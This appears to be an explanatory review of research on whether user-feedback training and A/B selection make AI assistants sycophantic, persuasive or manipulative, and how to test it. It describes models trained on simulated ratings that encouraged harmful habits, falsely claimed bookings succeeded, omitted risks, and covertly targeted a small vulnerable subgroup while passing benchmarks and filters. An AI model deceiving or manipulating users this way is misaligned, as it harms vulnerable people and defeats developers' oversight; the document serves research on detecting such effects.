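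Influence may rise for reasons unrelated to user feedback. Later checkpoints often explain things better, so they may change more minds even if no reward depended on users' reactions. The behaviour may also come from an earlier stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models whose weights are public. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already moved towards the suggested answer, and they moved further when the opinion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong.

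Counting changed answers would give a misleading picture of what later training did. Yao and colleagues measure how far a model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one:

lead = log(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer).

The remark reduces this lead, and the model switches its answer only if the lead disappears. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and the remark reduces it by 1.5, so the model switches. After more training, the lead is 5 and the remark reduces it by 3. The model now keeps its answer, although the remark moved it twice as far. In the real models, later training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so they switched less often without being harder to move.

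Backing down in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did. In the Tülu 3 family, this behaviour was strongest right after the model was trained to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at each later stage. Someone who compared only Tülu's base model with its final release would see a rise and might wrongly attribute it to preference training.

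### Removing the reward

A more direct test is to train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and the same other rewards, but leave the user-feedback reward out of one. Researchers then randomly assign people to the two models and estimate

E[Y(trained with the reward) − Y(trained without it)].

If the reward produced the influence, this difference should be clearly above zero. Training is partly random, so the developer should repeat both runs several times.

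Removing a reward also gives the remaining rewards more weight and may leave the model closer to its starting point. Its replies might become shorter or less informative, which could itself make users change less. A better comparison would keep a reward of the same strength but shuffle the ratings among replies before training, so that they no longer reflect which replies users liked.

The heart experiment at Meta varied the weight on user feedback but did not measure beliefs or mood. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test with ratings from real people. In 2023, people from 75 countries, 1,500 in all, had rated replies in their own conversations with language models. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B further, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also adapted to each person. Two years later, without knowing which model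 was which, 530 of the raters compared these versions with the original model and with one that had a description of the user in its instructions.

Participants rated the two trained versions 4.3 and 5.8 points higher out of 100 than the original. On ten-point scales, scored by another model, the trained versions were 0.50 points more sycophantic, 0.63 points more relationship-seeking and 0.46 points more specific than the other two models. With reply length and the other traits held equal, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with one 4.88 points higher. The increases in the two traits therefore correspond to about

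0.50 × 2.25 ≈ 1.1 points for sycophancy and 0.46 × 4.88 ≈ 2.2 points for specificity.

Training on ratings strengthened sycophancy, and people rewarded it, but they seem to have rewarded concrete, relevant answers more. The evidence about what people rewarded is only correlational, since the researchers did not vary the traits at random. The original model also had no extra training, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Participants did not report their beliefs or moods before and after, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained versions changed them.

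### Does changing the user raise the score?

Even if the influence disappears when the reward is removed, it may have been a side effect. For example, users may have liked a warm tone that also made them more confident in their plans. To show that the assistant learned to influence users, researchers have to show that the change in users itself raised the reward.

The direction of the change offers a clue. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a reward changes a model's behaviour. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. If a share p of the model's replies agree with a user's mistake, training changes that share by about

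β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

With p = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a reward gap of 0.5, agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points. If correcting the user gets the higher reward, agreement falls. If the model almost never agrees with mistakes before training, p is close to zero and light training barely changes it.

Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts in which the user had a fact wrong and collected 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less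 common on the others.

The same approach could apply to influence. Researchers would first find out whether users who become surer of their plans give better ratings or return more often, then check whether training shifted users in the direction that earns those rewards. An incidental effect could go either way, so it would match the rewarded direction about half the time by chance. Five unrelated outcomes would all match by chance only 1 time in 32, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result, though users' liking for warm replies could still explain all five.

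Cases where different rewards favour opposite changes make useful tests. For example, an assistant that persuades a lonely man to phone his sister may earn a thumbs-up but lose his next visit. If training the assistant on ratings made him more likely to phone her, and training it on return visits made him less likely to, that would be evidence that training produced the influence, because general friendliness would not explain both results.

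Researchers can also vary who gives the ratings. If an assistant earns higher ratings partly by changing the rater's beliefs, moods or preferences, training on users' own ratings should produce more influence than training on strangers' ratings of the same conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models, but for a different reason: people who hold a mistaken belief favour replies that share it, which could happen without anyone's beliefs changing. Questions on which users start out undecided would help separate the two explanations, because the assistant would have no existing view to agree with. The high share of thumbs-up in flagged Claude conversations is consistent with both explanations.

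### Influence aimed at the users who reward it

Some users might rate an assistant higher when it encourages a bad idea, while others would rate it lower. Learned influence should appear mainly in the first group. But a difference between the groups could also arise because the first group reacts more strongly to behaviour that everyone receives, or asks different questions. Researchers can check by replaying the same message and changing only what the assistant knows about the user. If the replies differ, they can repeat the test on checkpoints from before and after training on the reward to see whether training produced the difference. Some differences will still be harmless, such as a gentler tone with an anxious person.

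In a 2024 experiment with simulated users, Williams and colleagues showed that training on user feedback can produce this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harm. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to reply more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

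| Simulated situation | What led to higher ratings | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a harmful habit with a chatbot therapist | Support for the habit | Encouraged it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | No mention of the failure | Claimed success, or discouraged the booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | The user trying it and enjoying it | Left out the risks |
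| Asking a political question | Agreement | Agreed even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and then grew more extreme. In the therapy and political conversations, the model earned high ratings by agreeing with users, so it did not need to change them. The booking and advice situations fit the definition of learned influence better, because the booking model scored well when users falsely believed they had a ticket or lost interest in buying one, and the advice model scored well when its replies led users to act.

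Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give harmful encouragement low ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users while giving nearly all the others appropriate advice. Short profiles described the 2% as gullible and the rest as independent. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of each kind of user, the researchers replaced these descriptions with the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target users by colour even faster. A model merely responding to signs of gullibility would not have done this. When the opening messages gave no hint at all, the model had to infer each user's type from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of those with users who did not.

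In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a post about the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of users who reward harmful behaviour probably matters more than their share of all users. If so, a large product could be at risk even when such users are very rare. A group that supplies only 0.1% of a million ratings still provides a thousand examples.

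### What the tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for sycophancy and toxic language using standard benchmarks. Many scored about the same as before training, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of therapy users had done so, there was no difference. The test questions did not include the user profiles that set off the behaviour. In reply to a comment on the post, one of the team guessed that adding a description of a vulnerable user to each question would make the scores much worse. That works only if the tester knows which description to add, and the trigger could be a detail few testers would think to include, such as a user's favourite colour.

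The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, the text almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user and only occasionally mentioned exploiting a weakness.

The researchers also tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, however, filtering led the model to talk users out of booking instead of claiming success, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them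 from the milder ones that got through.

### Are simulated users too easy to game?

An obvious objection is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward by telling a language model to play gullible people. The trained model then learned what those people liked. This shows that a model can learn to exploit such a weakness through training, but not that real users have it or that their ratings reveal it clearly enough for a model to learn it. Real feedback, such as the hearts at Meta, is sparse and noisy, and companies combine it with other rewards.

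Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful behaviour. But such a minority might be harder for a model to recognise than simulated users with a label in their profiles.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real people did. They rewarded sycophancy about as much and valued relationship-seeking less. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Simulated users may therefore be a reasonable guide to average tastes but a poor guide to individual ones, which targeting depends on. The simulation covered ordinary participants, so it provides little evidence about how vulnerable people would rate harmful advice.

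Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour when they repeated the training with three sizes of another model, Gemma 2. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later studied models that compete for audiences, but their audiences were simulated too. No published study appears to have repeated the targeting experiment with real users. Doing so would mean giving people advice that the researchers expect to become harmful.

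### Training against real changes of opinion

Real people supplied the reward in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

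Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This experiment tests selection among replies rather than the usual kind of reinforcement learning, which would have used the reward model to update the chatbot's weights.

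Choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale for two open models, one small and one large. The small model's total effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the average gain was 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies differed less from one another. Training the open models just to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

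On the open models, the gain came with a fall of 2.22 percentage points in the share of factual claims that were accurate. The selected replies also contained more claims, and across the experiments the most persuasive approaches tended to include the most information. The false claims may have been a by-product of including more information. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

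A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. Those conversations did not use the persuasion reward, so this result doesn't show whether the reward's extra effect would also last.

The systems in these experiments were told to persuade people, and their reward measured persuasion directly. The results show that a system can change real people more when it optimises for doing so. They don't show that training on thumbs-up ratings has the same effect, because liking a reply and being persuaded by it can each happen without the other.

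The study's comparison of two GPT-4o versions comes closer to testing deployed products. When both were instructed to persuade, the March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, since the two versions were probably the same size. But outsiders don't know which changes made the newer version more persuasive, or whether user feedback contributed.

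### Selection through A/B tests

A company can select for influence even if no training reward depends on users. Suppose engineers make several candidate versions of an assistant for unrelated reasons, and the company releases whichever one brings the most people back. If versions that change users in some way also bring them back more often, the company will tend to release those versions. Engineers then build the next candidates from the released version, so the process repeats much as in natural selection.

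Even a weak link could matter over many releases. Suppose the candidates' influence has a correlation of 0.2 with their return rates. The best of five candidates will typically have a return rate 1.16 standard deviations above average, so its influence will be above average by about

0.2 × 1.16 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations,

measured against the differences between candidates. After ten such releases, influence would have risen by 2.3 of these units, provided that each new set of candidates varied as much as the first.

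Return visits do appear to matter in practice. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT. OpenAI used users' reactions to select its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and also trained the update with a reward based on thumbs-up ratings.

This kind of selection is probably weak. A decision to release or reject a version contains at most one bit of information, whereas training can draw on millions of rated replies. People also return because an assistant is accurate or fast, and these qualities may decide most tests, while chance differences decide others. A short test will miss influence that takes months to bring users back. Selection could even reduce influence, since a pushy assistant may drive people away. A company can also reject a popular version if its staff dislike how it behaves.

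Comparing released versions of an assistant with the candidates they were chosen over would help to test whether selection favours influence. If it does, the released versions should change users' beliefs, moods or preferences more, on average. The released versions may also be more useful, so the fairest comparisons are between candidates that did equally well on tests of accuracy and helpfulness. If the more influential of these were still released more often, selection probably favoured the influence or something closely tied to it. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the users whose beliefs or moods changed were the ones who came back.

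### What no study has yet joined together

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to show both that a deployed assistant changed its users and that training or selection strengthened the behaviour that caused the change because the change raised a score. The closest studies each show only part of this.

| Study | Source of the reward | What grew stronger | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
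| Han and colleagues | Hearts from users of Meta AI | Behaviour that attracts hearts | Any measure of users' beliefs, moods or preferences |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Manipulation and targeting | Real people |
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM-X) | Real people's ratings | Sycophancy and relationship-seeking | Changes in people, and a deployed product |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real changes of opinion | Persuasion | A reward based on approval, and a deployed product |

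Outsiders can't fill these gaps for a commercial assistant without the company's help. They would need checkpoints from before and after each stage of training that used a user-feedback reward, and a copy trained without that reward. They would also need the reward model, to see which replies it scores highly, and the A/B test results for both released and rejected candidates. To measure changes in users, they would have to survey both the people who received the update and a holdout group who didn't.

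The company could keep the model's weights private by hosting the checkpoints on its own computers and letting researchers send them messages or assign study participants to them. Retraining a leading model without one reward could be expensive, but the company could repeat only the last stage of training, or use a smaller model first. Researchers would have to measure both the assistant's behaviour and the changes in people, as Akbulut and colleagues did in experiments in Britain, the United States and India.

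Detecting whether an assistant targets particular users also requires access to users' conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a language model can check for harmful replies only if it is given the kinds of conversation the assistant was trained on, which usually only the developer has. A company could run outside researchers' classifiers on its own systems and return only totals, as Anthropic has done in a pilot. The totals would have to be broken down by the user traits the assistant can detect, because an average over all users could hide behaviour aimed at 2% of them.
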